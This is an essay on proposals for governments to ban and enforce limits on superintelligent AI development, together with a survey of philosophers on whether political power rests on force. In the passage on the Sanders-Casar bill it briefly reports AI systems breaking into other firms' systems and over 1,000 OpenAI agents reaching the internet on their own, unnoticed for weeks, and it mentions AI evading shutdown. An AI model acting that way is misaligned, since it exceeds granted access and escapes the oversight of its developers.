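# State Coercion Against Private AI Development: Its Legitimacy, and the Claim That Political Power Comes from Force

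## What the proposals would let states do to AI developers

Since 2023, some researchers, campaigners and legislators have proposed that governments forbid the development of the most powerful artificial intelligence and enforce the ban. Their main worry is superintelligence, meaning AI much more capable than humans at all cognitive tasks, which they think nobody yet knows how to control. The proposals differ widely on what a state may do to a developer that breaks the ban. If a company secretly trained a forbidden model, one proposal would require the government to persuade a judge before acting. Others would let the government fine or dissolve the company, imprison its executives for up to twenty years, or put its chips under guard. If the company is in a country that has refused to join the ban, the most severe proposals call for other governments to cut off that country's chip supply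 and, as a last resort, destroy the data centre from the air.

People who argue about when such treatment would be justified often invoke the old claim that political power ultimately rests on the capacity to use force. Both the question and the claim are phrased in words that people use interchangeably in ordinary speech, so it helps to distinguish them before looking at the proposals.

### A tax demand and a robber's demand

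Coercion is getting someone to act, or not to act, by force or by the threat of a penalty. A man with a knife who demands $1,000 in an alley is using coercion. A tax office that sends a letter demanding $1,000 does so more politely, but it is also using coercion because it threatens a penalty for not paying.

Political power is the ability to get a population to comply with decisions, by whatever means. A government that collects taxes has it, even though most taxpayers never deal with the police over their taxes. Their employer deducts the money, or they pay out of habit or because they think they should. A robber doesn't have political power, because he controls only one person for about a minute.

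Authority is a right to give orders that others have a duty to obey. If the tax office has authority, cheating on taxes is wrong even for someone who would never get caught. Hardly anyone would say that a robbery victim does wrong by hiding a second wallet from the robber.

Legitimacy here means the moral justification of a state's rule or of a particular coercive act. An act can be legitimate even when the actor lacks authority. For example, a bystander who wrestles the car keys away from a drunk driver is probably justified in using force but has no standing right to command the driver. A government that acts against a company on foreign soil may be in much the same position. Perceived legitimacy, by contrast, is the belief among the ruled that their ruler has the right to rule. Surveys and experiments can measure that belief but cannot show whether it is correct, and a popular government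 may do unjustifiable things with the support of most of its citizens.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and one of the best-known advocates of a ban, discusses the tax example in his essay *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction*. He starts from the humorist P. J. O'Rourke's remark that all tax revenue comes from holding a gun to somebody's head. Yudkowsky agrees that taxation rests on the threat of force, but he thinks ordinary people are right to distinguish it from banditry, because a well-functioning state uses violence that people can predict and avoid, and that comes from a short list of sources whose rules they can learn. In his view, this is the point of the state's monopoly of force. The sociologist Max Weber defined the state by that monopoly, meaning its successful claim that only it may use or license physical force in its territory.

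Predictability is valuable, but legitimacy requires much more, and Yudkowsky does not claim otherwise. One of his examples is a peasant who must give up two thirds of the harvest but can stay safe by doing so. A protection racket with a fixed monthly rate would also meet his criterion. Still, the criterion gives a fair first test for any law against AI development, which is whether a developer who wanted to stay out of trouble could tell in advance what to avoid.

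### Judges, fines and licences

The least demanding proposal for developers comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. Anthropic had been circulating the draft AI safety bill in the US Congress when Politico published it on October 16, 2026. The government could block a model under the draft only by showing a court an imminent catastrophic risk, The Next Web reported that month in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*. The draft defines a catastrophe as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage, according to Kyrylenko (2026) in *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Defines Catastrophe as More Than 50 Casualties*.

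That threshold is low for a catastrophe, since a bad train crash would meet it. The "imminent" requirement is harder to satisfy. Officials who feared that a model would become dangerous after another year of improvement would struggle to persuade the judge, and much of the evidence they needed would be on the company's own servers. The company would have a good deal of protection, because the government would have to prove its case to an independent court. The company would face the usual penalties for contempt only if it then defied the court's order. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

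The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, lets the European Commission fine the provider of a general-purpose model up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. This is a serious threat to most businesses, but a company can still choose to pay the fine and continue, and one that expects superintelligence to be worth trillions of dollars could treat 3% of turnover as a cost of doing business. People who think superintelligence might kill everyone will therefore want a penalty that a rich company cannot simply pay.

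Licensing would require a developer to get the state's permission before going ahead, whereas fines and court orders let it proceed until the state objects. Proceeding without a licence is an offence even if nobody is harmed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, consider tight licensing as an alternative to a ban and reject it, arguing that nobody, including the regulators who would issue the licences, knows how to align advanced AI with human values. Their argument seems right for superintelligence. A regulator that could not tell a safe system from an unsafe one would have to refuse every application, which would make licensing a ban in practice.

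In the U.S. Senate, a bill that Bernie Sanders introduced in March 2026, *To impose a moratorium on the construction of new data centers* (2026), would halt construction until Congress passes a law protecting the public from the dangers of AI. Existing data centres could continue training models. Another Senate bill, introduced in 2025 by Josh Hawley, a Republican, would set up a Department of Energy programme to evaluate advanced AI and draw up options in case superintelligence seemed likely to arise, "including potential nationalization". The bill would only require the programme to set out these options, but nationalisation itself would take the whole enterprise from its owners, which goes far beyond any fine in the European law.

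### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Sanders, an independent from Vermont, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, announced a much stricter bill on September 3, 2026, and introduced it on September 23. The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act would permanently outlaw superintelligence in the United States, pause work on the most advanced AI short of that level, and create a cabinet-level Department of Artificial Intelligence to enforce the rules.

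The definition of superintelligence changed between the September 3 announcement and the introduced bill. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary accompanying the announcement, covered any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. Under the introduced bill, a system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, according to Stan (2026) in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. An AI about as good as a competent professional at a wide range of office work would have been illegal to build under the September 3 wording, but the later wording would not ban it on that basis. Both versions are broader than the usual meaning of superintelligence, which requires a system to be far ahead of humans at everything. The bill also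 counts a system as superintelligent if it could plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, regardless of how its performance compares with that of humans.

Because nobody can be sure beforehand which training run will produce such a system, the bill also includes a pause on systems above a compute threshold. Training an AI model means adjusting its internal parameters through an enormous number of calculations, and a compute threshold is the number of calculations above which a rule applies. Stan gives the bill's threshold as 10^25 operations. The pause would start at once and have no fixed end date, lasting until the new department is fully staffed and has set clear rules. A president who declined to staff the department would apparently prolong the pause, so even one who opposed regulation would have a reason to staff it.

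Once the pause ended, Stan reports, firms could develop or sell advanced AI only under a charter from the new department. Each advanced system would need federal approval before deployment, according to an Associated Press story published in Fortune as *‘It doesn’t take a genius to say, 'slow it down''* (2026). The department would monitor frontier systems throughout their life cycle and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to evade a shutdown command. It would also supervise the destruction of any superintelligence that was built.

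The bill's third set of rules extends beyond superintelligence itself to any "superintelligence precursor characteristic", meaning a trait that "could lead to" superintelligence. According to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026), the bill lists six such traits, beginning with the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research. Nobody may develop, possess, fund or deploy a system with even one of them, and the ban on deployment includes use inside the company. The bill therefore threatens investors who fund such a system and engineers who keep a copy of one, even if the public never sees it. Critics object to this breadth. The bill only partly meets Yudkowsky's test of predictability, because a developer can count operations before a training run begins but can often find out what the model is able to do only afterwards.

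The penalties apply to anyone who tries to violate or circumvent the bans and pauses. Individuals face up to 20 years in prison, which the sponsors compare to existing penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Reason points out that the criminal provisions cover reckless violations as well as intentional ones. Recklessness in criminal law generally means consciously disregarding a serious risk, so an executive who knew there was a real chance of producing superintelligence and went ahead could be convicted even if producing it was never the goal.

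Companies would face what Sanders and Casar call "the corporate death penalty". Their summary does not define the phrase, but in American usage it normally means that the state dissolves a corporation or revokes its right to do business. This would punish shareholders and employees who may have known nothing about the forbidden project, and it would not by itself stop the researchers from working elsewhere or eliminate copies of the model. It makes more sense as a deterrent than as a punishment, because a company could not treat the penalty as an expense.

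Congress would authorise these powers by passing the statute, and in a criminal case the government would still have to convince a court that the accused had broken it. The sponsors also appeal to the companies' own promises. *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*, the announcement from Sen. Bernie Sanders's office, cites statements by Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta that they would pause or stop development if their technology outran their ability to operate it safely. It contrasts those promises with recent cases in which the three companies acknowledged that their AI had broken into other firms' systems. In one episode, more than 1,000 AI agents at OpenAI got onto the internet on their own and exchanged tens of thousands of messages, and OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice. On this account, the bill would hold the companies to their word. That is a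 reasonable argument against a company that made such a promise and now complains of surprise, but it does much less to justify imprisoning people at a firm that never promised anything.

The Associated Press described the bill as unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress where its sponsors introduced it. Reason reports that Casar, in an interview released on November 11, called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress. It would target recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that repeatedly designs better AI, and Casar thought it might attract some Republicans.

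### A treaty under Washington and Beijing

An American statute could not by itself stop AI development in other countries. The Sanders and Casar bill would make it US policy to seek international agreements and to use tools such as export controls, but it could not imprison a developer in Shenzhen. Yudkowsky recalls telling the backers of a proposed national halt to data-centre building that a superintelligence could kill them just as easily from a data centre in another country. Scher and colleagues, who work at MIRI, estimated in 2025 that if the United States paused alone, it might have around six months before the nearest Chinese company caught up.

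They published a full draft treaty in November 2025, with a commentary on each article. It would last until the danger had passed, potentially for decades. Its central rule would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the figure in the American bill. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would face no oversight. Further training of existing models would have a separate cap of 10^23 operations, since anyone can download many of these models and no government can recall them.

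The draft would therefore prohibit training on a scale that companies had already reached when it was written. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had passed 10^24. Scher and colleagues deliberately chose a low limit. They would prefer to restrict models by capability, but nobody can reliably predict a model's capabilities before training, whereas operations can be counted.

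To enforce the limit, the draft also regulates hardware. Any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 of Nvidia's widely used H100 AI chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared and monitored facility. The cutoff is based partly on how long it would take to reach the draft's thresholds with unmonitored chips. At half its peak speed in a low-precision format, one H100 performs about 10^15 operations a second, so someone with 16 of them could reach the lower threshold of 10^22 operations in roughly a week but would need about two years to reach the upper threshold of 10^24. The cutoff is also meant to let hobbyists ignore the treaty, since very few private individuals own this much equipment.

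Suppose France has joined the treaty and a French firm plans a training run of 10^23 operations, well below the banned level. The French government must report the run beforehand and provide all of the training code and data. Inspectors at the facility representing the United States and China must then both approve the run in writing, and either may refuse or demand changes. The firm may use only techniques on an approved list. If the model shows worrying abilities during training, the treaty's technical body can order a halt.

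The United States and China have this role because the draft puts them in charge of the whole structure. An Executive Council, initially made up of those two states alone, sets policy and the budget, appoints the head of the technical body and approves challenge inspections. Its positive decisions need consensus, and each member can veto the technical body's decisions. In urgent cases the head of that body can change the thresholds at once, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the council approves it. Scher and colleagues openly say that this arrangement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities". That is hard to fault as a prediction about who would have to agree, but it doesn't settle whether the United States and China would have any right to command a firm in Lyon. France would have consented by joining, which gives the arrangement some legitimacy, although Scher and colleagues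 also expect economic sanctions to help persuade reluctant countries to join.

Governments would have 120 days to locate every cluster above the limit, register it, and bring it into a declared facility. They could demand reports from owners, search sales records, and send the police after anyone who seemed to be hiding chips. The draft does not call for confiscation in most cases. Large data centres could stay where they are, under private ownership, with inspectors and cameras inside, but owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a bigger site and use them remotely. If the technical body could not verify what a set of chips was doing, the chips would have to be switched off. The draft suggests that the US government could rely on eminent domain, its power to take private property for public purposes if it pays compensation.

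The restriction on research is probably the hardest part of the draft to reconcile with liberal habits. The authors argue that banning large training runs is not enough because algorithms improve. On the estimate they use, the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. A model that takes 10^24 operations today would then take only 10^22 in a little over four years, so a training run at the monitoring threshold could produce a model the ban was meant to prevent. If this continued, dangerous training would eventually be possible on consumer computers. The draft therefore has governments prohibit research that would substantially improve general-purpose AI or make training much cheaper, along with work on better AI chips. Governments also may not assist or share prohibited research, including by funding, teaching or publishing it. Work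 on particular applications such as medical diagnosis stays legal. Since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the relevant skills, the authors think that interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence services could keep track of them. They call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and say they would rather avoid it.

The treaty's articles on training, chips and research set no fines or prison terms. Each government must "prohibit and prevent" the banned activity within its jurisdiction and punish it under its own criminal law, as the United States did for the Chemical Weapons Convention through a 1998 statute. The same forbidden training run might therefore bring a developer a fine in one country and decades in prison in another. The treaty's definitions also include a presumption that AI development which breaks the training limits without authorisation is meant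 to create superintelligence. A company prosecuted for exceeding the limit to build a better translation program would therefore be treated as having tried to create superintelligence.

The draft treaty denies non-parties the relevant AI chips and chip factories "for the safety of the Parties and of all life on Earth". Requests from non-parties to buy AI chips or the machines that make them would be refused by default. Parties must also assist, or at least not impede, reasonable measures by other parties to prevent the development of superintelligence in non-party states, so countries that never signed would also be subject to the treaty's main prohibition.

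Enforcement begins with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans. If those fail, countries could disrupt, slow or impede the project by other means. The draft calls its coercive measures "Protective Actions" and covers them in Article XII, while Article XI sets up a process for resolving disputes so that parties do not take such actions unnecessarily. Members can also be targets. According to the commentary, one advantage of gathering chips into known places is that other parties could more easily disable them if a member persisted in breaking the rules. The drafters considered requiring data centres to stand away from cities but decided against it, partly because they think a violator's data centre can probably be shut down "without much collateral damage". This is plausible for a cut power line or a cyberattack, but the harm from a missile would depend heavily on who is in the building and what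 is next door.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such a treaty does not exist and that parts of it could serve an authoritarian government. They think the danger of authoritarianism is greater in the alternative, a race in which perhaps one to ten people end up controlling a superintelligence.

### Destroying a data centre

In a 2023 article for TIME magazine, two years before his colleagues published their draft, Yudkowsky wrote that governments should "be willing to destroy a rogue datacenter by airstrike". This is the most extreme means of enforcement in the proposals. The phrase became notorious and was often misquoted, and *Only Law Can Prevent Extinction* is partly an attempt to explain what he meant.

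Yudkowsky meant that states should use armed force to protect an existing international ban from anyone who defied it after diplomacy had failed. He writes that a conventional missile "will do quite well" against a data centre, and he did not propose nuclear strikes. He also did not call for private violence, which he thinks would be useless as well as wrong. If an attacker wrecked one company, its rivals would buy the chips it no longer needed, and if one researcher died, another would find the same result a few months later. A ban can work only if it applies everywhere and reliably, which a lone attacker with a truck bomb cannot achieve. Yudkowsky intends this argument to persuade even readers who are prepared to set morality aside, and it should.

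Those clarifications correct the misquotations, but the proposal would still allow an attack on a nuclear-armed state. Yudkowsky imagines that North Korea, which has around 50 nuclear weapons, steals chips and builds an unmonitored data centre. He says the great powers should tell it plainly to shut the site down, or they will destroy it with conventional weapons. He doubts that North Korea would respond with a nuclear attack, since that would end badly for its rulers. But he would accept the risk, because he believes the data centre threatens everyone on Earth. His whole case depends on that premise, since someone who put the chance of extinction from one rogue data centre at one in a million would be mad to take the same risk.

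Yudkowsky defends the blunt wording on practical grounds, arguing that wars have started because one side failed to understand what the other would fight over. He mentions a view among historians that Hitler took polite British warnings about Poland for weakness, and a similar misunderstanding before Saddam Hussein invaded Kuwait in 1990. A government that knows exactly which act will bring an attack can choose not to commit it. A clearly announced strike therefore largely meets his standard of predictable and avoidable force for the government that receives the warning, though the technicians working at the target may never have heard of it.

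The airstrike differs most from the milder measures in how it is authorised. An American executive imprisoned under the Sanders and Casar bill would be punished under a statute passed by an elected Congress. A French company that had to switch off its chips would at least be bound by a treaty that France had signed. North Korea, in Yudkowsky's example, has agreed to nothing, so any claim the treaty powers might have on its obedience cannot come from consent. They would be acting on their own decision and would have to justify the strike by the danger itself, as a bystander does when he takes a drunk driver's keys. But North Korea has nuclear weapons, and its leaders may sincerely believe that what they are doing is safe.

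## Does political power come from force? The philosophers' arguments

A defender of the airstrike might reply that North Korea's refusal to sign the treaty changes very little, because every government ultimately rests on force and the treaty powers would only be treating North Korea as states already treat their own citizens. People have argued about the idea that government rests on force since the fifth century BC, though its best-known version is Mao Zedong's remark that political power grows out of the barrel of a gun.

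Philosophers who disagree about whether political power comes from force have often been arguing about different claims, because the slogan covers three. The first is that states began in conquest. The second is that political power still depends on force, so people would soon ignore the decisions of a state that could no longer use it. The third is a moral claim, that whoever has the most force has the right to rule. Anyone can accept one of these and reject the others. For example, a historian may think that William the Conqueror took England by force in 1066, but that he had no right to rule it and that hardly anyone in England today pays taxes because of the threat of force.

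### Did states begin in conquest?

Franz Oppenheimer, a German sociologist of the early twentieth century, thought that states began in conquest. In his account, herders conquered farmers and learned to let them live so that they could tax them every year, rather than kill and rob them once. The eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume argued in *Of the Original Contract* that the first leaders "in the woods and desarts" could only have governed with their neighbours' agreement, because people are roughly equal in bodily strength. But he also held that almost every government in recorded history began in usurpation or conquest.

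Whether a state's power seems to come from force depends largely on where one starts its history. Australian colonists voted for federation in a series of referendums, and in 1901 six colonies became one country without fighting each other. But the colonies stood on land that British settlers had taken from Aboriginal people, often by killing them.

Political power probably did come from force in most old states, but conquest may explain how a dynasty began without explaining why anyone obeys it a century later. The French judge Étienne de La Boétie, in *The Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, which he wrote around 1550, accepts that men at first submit "under constraint and by force". But he says those who come after them obey without regret, because they have never known anything else.

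A violent founding also can't settle whether a government is legitimate now. Nearly all governments have one, so if it made them illegitimate, or if conquest gave them a right to rule, Denmark would be no more legitimate than North Korea.

### Does force give a right to rule?

In Plato's *Republic*, written around 375 BC, the rhetoric teacher Thrasymachus tells Socrates that justice is nothing but the advantage of the stronger. He explains that every government makes laws to suit itself and punishes anyone who breaks them as a wrongdoer. He may only be observing that the strong decide what people call just. That is often true, but it doesn't give anyone a right to anything. To support the moral claim, he would have to mean that people really ought to do what benefits the strong.

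Socrates answers that rulers make mistakes. Suppose a king orders a war that will ruin him. If justice means obeying the ruler, his subjects should march, but if it means serving the ruler's advantage, they should stay at home. Thrasymachus replies that a ruler, strictly speaking, isn't a ruler at the moment he errs, just as a doctor who prescribes the wrong medicine isn't acting as a doctor. This badly weakens his position, because the right to rule now belongs to someone who always knows what he is doing, and a strong man with a large army and poor judgement no longer has it.

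The other ancient text that people cite for the moral claim is the Greek historian Thucydides's account of Melos, a small island that had stayed neutral in the war between Athens and Sparta. In 416 BC the Athenians landed more than 3,400 men there and told the Melians to become a tribute-paying ally or face destruction. Their envoys said that "the strong do what they can and the weak suffer what they must". The envoys did not claim that the Melians had a duty to submit, though readers often take the line to mean that might makes right. They refused to discuss right at all. They declined to argue that their victory over Persia had earned them an empire, and said that questions of right arise only between equals in power.

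Jean-Jacques Rousseau argued against the moral claim in *The Social Contract* (1762) by working out its consequences. If force creates right, then any greater force inherits the right of the one it overcomes, and a rebel is justified as soon as he can get away with rebelling. The ruler's right lasts exactly as long as his ability to compel people, so the word "right" adds nothing to the word "force". On this principle, an AI company that acquired the means to defeat the army would also acquire the right to govern, a conclusion that people who want the state to control AI companies would presumably reject.

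Rousseau also uses the example of a robber. A brigand with a pistol stops him at the edge of a wood, and he has to give up his purse. Rousseau asks whether his conscience would oblige him to hand it over even if he could keep it, since the pistol "is also a power". He grants that giving in to force can be prudent but denies that this makes it a duty.

A better argument for conquest, which Rousseau found in the Dutch jurist Hugo Grotius, is that the victor may kill the defeated, so he may spare them in return for their obedience, and both sides gain. Rousseau replies that war is a relation between states, and that soldiers who lay down their arms become ordinary men again, whom nobody may kill. The victor therefore has no right to their lives that he could exchange for their obedience.

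Thomas Hobbes, the English philosopher whom people usually name as the great defender of force, did not believe that victory alone gives a right to rule either. He thought the conqueror's right came from the promise of obedience that the defeated make to save their lives. Unlike Rousseau, he considered a promise made in fear of death binding. Rousseau seems to have the better argument here, since no modern court would enforce a contract that someone signed at gunpoint. But both thought that a right to rule requires consent, and they disagreed about what counts as consent.

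The British legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart made a related point about law in *The Concept of Law* (1961). The nineteenth-century jurist John Austin had described laws as, roughly, orders backed by threats. Hart asks how a law would then differ from a gunman's order to hand over money. After the robbery, we would say that the victim *was obliged* to hand it over, but not that he *had an obligation* to. The first statement is about his beliefs and motives, since he complied because he thought the gunman would shoot. The second would be about a rule, and it could be true whatever he believed. A conscript still has a legal obligation to report for duty after he has fled abroad and become certain that nobody will find him. He would no longer have that obligation if obligations consisted of threats.

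Hart's distinction shows that force alone doesn't create obligations, but a legal obligation may not be a moral one. Under the US Fugitive Slave Act of 1850, ordinary citizens had a legal obligation to help catch people who had escaped from slavery, though few would now say they had a moral obligation to do so. Similarly, a developer who breaks a properly enacted AI law violates a legal obligation, but whether the state had the moral authority to impose it remains an open question that superior force can't settle.

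### The case that power depends on force

One could give up the moral claim entirely and still think that political power depends on force. Hobbes's argument for this starts from mistrust. If you and I agree to stop fighting, whoever disarms first takes a risk, because he has no assurance that the other will follow. This is why Hobbes writes in *Leviathan* (1651) that "covenants, without the sword, are but words". If a ruler is strong enough to punish whichever of us cheats, each of us can safely keep his word. Hobbes also argues that people could not manage without such a ruler. If a great multitude could keep the peace with no "common Power to keep them all in awe", he says, then all mankind could do the same, and no one would need government.

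The mistrust is real, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft treaty is largely an attempt to deal with it between the United States and China. The challenge is less convincing, because villages and trade associations often keep agreements without police. Their members know each other and can shun anyone who cheats. Keeping agreements is harder among millions of strangers, so Hobbes's argument is much stronger for states than for groups in general.

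Max Weber drew a similar connection in his 1919 lecture *Politics as a Vocation*. He argued that the state can't be defined by its goals, only by its special means, physical force. He quoted Trotsky's remark that every state is founded on force and agreed with it, but added that force "is certainly not the normal or the only means of the state". He defined the state by its monopoly of *legitimate* force, meaning force that people regard as legitimate. He attributed people's obedience to custom, devotion to an exceptional leader, and belief in the legality of the rules. Quoting Weber for the view that the state is just a successful gang leaves out most of his argument.

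Mao had more immediate reasons for his version. In April 1927 the Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek turned on his Communist allies and had many of them killed. At an emergency meeting on August 7, Mao told the surviving Communist leaders that political power comes from the barrel of a gun. His remark seems to have made little impression, since he later complained that the meeting had not dealt seriously with military problems.

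Mao returned to the line on November 6, 1938, during the war with Japan, in a speech to the Party's Central Committee (Mao 1938, in *Selected Works of Mao Tse-tung*). He supported it with evidence from recent Chinese politics. Between 1924 and 1927 the Communists had neglected the army and concentrated on mass organisation, and the whole movement collapsed when the Nationalists attacked. Tan Yen-kai, a bureaucrat in Hunan, refused to be civil governor unless he could be military governor too. The small Youth Party had no army and made no progress.

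This is good evidence about a country divided among warlords. Mao says that China was unusual in this respect. In other countries, he says, a political party does not need its own troops, and Communists in capitalist democracies should spend a long time working through parliament and the trade unions. He did believe that revolution everywhere must end in armed struggle and that the army is the chief component of state power, but his evidence that a party without guns is helpless comes from a country that had no parliament.

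In the next sentence of the speech, Mao says that "the Party commands the gun" and that the gun must never command the Party. He also warns his listeners against following Chang Kuo-tao, a Communist whom he accuses of seeking military power for himself. This is awkward for the simple reading of the slogan, because Party secretaries were no better armed than the soldiers they commanded. If power just grew out of guns, the soldiers should have been giving the orders. Mao's answer was to build up the Party inside the army. He is right that guns make it possible to create Party organisations, schools and culture, but somebody must already be persuading the first men with guns to use them for the Party.

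### The ruler's guards

Hume had explained why this problem arises everywhere. The governed vastly outnumber their governors, so force is always on the side of the governed, and his *Of the First Principles of Government* concludes that rulers have "nothing to support them but opinion". He applies this even to military despots. A sultan of Egypt might drive his unarmed subjects "like brute beasts", but he had to lead his Mamluks, the slave soldiers who kept him in power, by their opinion. Hume's other example is the Praetorian Guard, which protected the Roman emperors but also murdered several of them and auctioned off the throne in AD 193.

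Hume argues that a ruler cannot control even his guards through fear alone, because one man's physical strength does not reach far. Any further power must rest "either on our own opinion, or on the presumed opinion of others". He therefore ranks fear as a secondary principle of government, along with self-interest and affection. The primary principles are the beliefs that government is useful, that its rulers have a right to power, and that people have a right to their property. In his essay on the original contract, Hume says that even navies and armies get their force from authority that already exists.

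Socrates had made a rougher version of the point when he told Thrasymachus that even a gang of thieves will get nothing done if its members cheat one another. La Boétie explained in more detail how a tyrant depends on others. Five or six people have the tyrant's ear and share in his plunder. They have six hundred under them who profit in turn, and the six hundred have six thousand under them. La Boétie thought this chain of people with something to gain protected the tyrant better than cavalry could. He concluded that a people could bring down a tyrant without fighting, just by refusing to serve him.

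The most surprising support comes from *Behemoth*, Hobbes's history of the English Civil War, where he says that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". Ingrid Creppell (2003), in *The Democratic Element in Hobbes's Behemoth*, treats this claim as central to the book. She argues that the king lost partly because he had no creed to set against his opponents'. She also quotes Hobbes's warning that a state can compel obedience but cannot change the minds of people who think they have the better reasons, and that suppressing their doctrines only unites and angers them.

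In *Hobbes' Minor Works*, an essay that a blog of his writings reissued in 2016, the Victorian judge James Fitzjames Stephen cites Hobbes's estimate that England had enough trained soldiers for an army of 60,000. Hobbes thought there would have been no war if the king had fully commanded them. He blamed the king's lack of control on preachers, on an education in Greek and Roman authors who praised liberty, and on the ignorance of ordinary people, of whom perhaps not one in ten thousand knew what right anyone had to command him. Hobbes still wanted an absolute ruler backed by force, but his remedy for the lack of one was to reform the universities.

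### A hundred soldiers

Hume's phrase "the presumed opinion of others" covers a case to which La Boétie gave too little attention. A tyrant falls if all his servants stop serving at once, but a servant who stops alone will probably be hanged. Each servant's choice therefore depends on what he expects the others to do.

Suppose a ruler has 100 soldiers, each of whom will obey orders only if he expects at least 60 of the others to obey. If everyone expects full obedience, each soldier counts on 99 others and obeys, and if everyone expects a general mutiny, each counts on nobody and refuses. Either expectation turns out to be correct. These are the only two stable outcomes, meaning that no soldier wants to change what he is doing while the others carry on. The soldiers have the same rifles in both cases, and they may have the same private opinion of the ruler.

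A single extra refusal can move the army abruptly from one state to the other. Suppose each of 100 soldiers expects his comrades to do today whatever they did yesterday, and parades only if he expects at least 60 others to. If 39 refuse one morning, each of the 61 who parade sees 60 others, which is just enough, so they return the next day. The 39 see 61 men on parade, so they return too, and the mutiny ends. If 40 refuse instead, each of the 60 who parade sees only 59 others, so they stay away the next day. The 40 see 60 men on parade, so they turn up on the second day, but the other 60 are missing. On the third day nobody parades.

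This supports Hume's claim that a ruler depends on belief, but the belief can simply be each soldier's expectation that the others will obey. Every soldier could think the ruler a usurper and a fool and still obey him for that reason. The ruler can therefore have political power with no perceived legitimacy.

Fear alone may also explain the soldiers' rule of thumb. Perhaps the army shoots mutineers, and it takes about 60 loyal men to round up the rest. Then each soldier obeys because he is afraid, and he is right to be afraid because the others obey. Hume was correct that fear could not have started this by itself, since someone first had to believe that mutineers would be shot. But once soldiers are obeying, the fear and the belief support each other, and it isn't obvious why Hume should call either one primary.

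Weapons also affect how large a shock the army can survive. If the ruler buys machine guns, so that 20 loyal men can control the rest, each soldier needs to expect only 20 others to obey. The army can then recover from about 80 refusals on one morning, up from 39. A larger shock could still cause total collapse. Alternatively, the ruler can pay 60 men so well that they will obey no matter what the others do. The army then can't collapse as long as he can pay them, because every other soldier can count on those 60 to obey. This is roughly La Boétie's chain of profiteers, and it helps explain why dictators spend so much on their bodyguards.

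### Force as a reserve

The American sociologist Talcott Parsons suggested in the 1960s that force backs political power much as gold once backed currency. Under a gold standard, people accepted banknotes partly because they could exchange them for gold. The bank never held enough gold to redeem every note at once, but it didn't need to as long as few people asked. A government likewise issues far more orders than it could ever enforce, so widespread disobedience can overwhelm it as a run can overwhelm a bank. Take a city of a million people with 3,000 police officers. If one resident in a thousand defies a new rule, the police have 1,000 people to deal with and can probably cope. If one in twenty does, they have 50,000 and can't enforce the rule.

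Parsons's comparison explains how force can be essential to a state that seldom uses it. It also explains why constant use of force can be a sign of weakness, as a queue of people demanding gold was for a bank. The comparison is weaker in one respect, because currencies turned out not to need gold. The United States stopped exchanging dollars for gold in 1971, and people kept using them. A government probably could not give up force in the same way, since even the dollar still depends partly on it. One reason people want dollars is that they must use them to pay American taxes, which the state enforces.

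Hart gives force a similar role for a different reason. He thought that most people in a decent society would keep its rules voluntarily, but that they would be foolish to do so if cheats could exploit them. On his view, punishment exists mainly to assure these people that others will comply too. An AI company that would gladly stop training larger models if its competitors also stopped is in this position. The threat of prison would help assure it that its competitors would stop, even if the company didn't need to be threatened itself.

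### Arendt and government by terror

Hannah Arendt, a German-born political theorist who had fled the Nazis, thought these arguments overstated the role of force. In *On Violence* (1970), she defined power as the human ability to act together, which belongs to a group and lasts only as long as the group does. Violence relies on implements, and one person with enough of them can use it against many. She answered Mao directly, writing that a gun can produce instant obedience and violence can destroy power, but neither can create power.

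Melos fits her account well. The islanders refused the Athenian terms and held out under siege until the following winter, when some of their own people betrayed them. The Athenians killed all the men they captured, sold the women and children into slavery, and sent 500 colonists to live there. They took the island but never got the Melians to obey them. Their motive also fits, because they attacked largely to influence what their other subjects believed. Their envoys had said that Melos's friendship would do Athens more harm than its hostility, since the rest of the empire would take the friendship as a sign of weakness.

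Regimes that survive by terror are harder for Arendt to explain. Soviet records show that Stalin's secret police shot about 680,000 people in 1937 and 1938, and he later had the police chief who ran most of the killing shot too. People went on working, filling quotas and denouncing their neighbours. If political power means getting people to comply, Stalin had it. Arendt would call his rule terror, her word for what remains when violence has destroyed power and stays in control. If so, she and Mao disagree about Stalin only over whether to call his control "power".

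She did make a testable claim, that no government has ever relied on violence alone. Even a totalitarian ruler, she wrote, needs the secret police and their informers. History seems to support this. In March 1991, after Saddam Hussein's army had lost Kuwait, rebels seized most of Iraq's provinces. The Republican Guard, his best-paid and best-equipped troops, stayed loyal and crushed the rising within weeks, killing tens of thousands of people. Saddam stayed in power for another twelve years, until a foreign army removed him. In Romania, a crowd in Bucharest began to boo Nicolae Ceaușescu during a televised speech on December 21, 1989. The next day the army changed sides, though it had the same tanks as the day before, and on Christmas Day soldiers shot him.

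So terror can keep a regime in power for decades against the wishes of most of the population, as long as the regime doesn't also have to use it against most of the people who carry it out. Arendt wrote that robot soldiers would get around this limit by removing the human factor, and might let one man with a button destroy whomever he pleased. Hume's argument doesn't cover robot soldiers either, because it assumes that guards have opinions.

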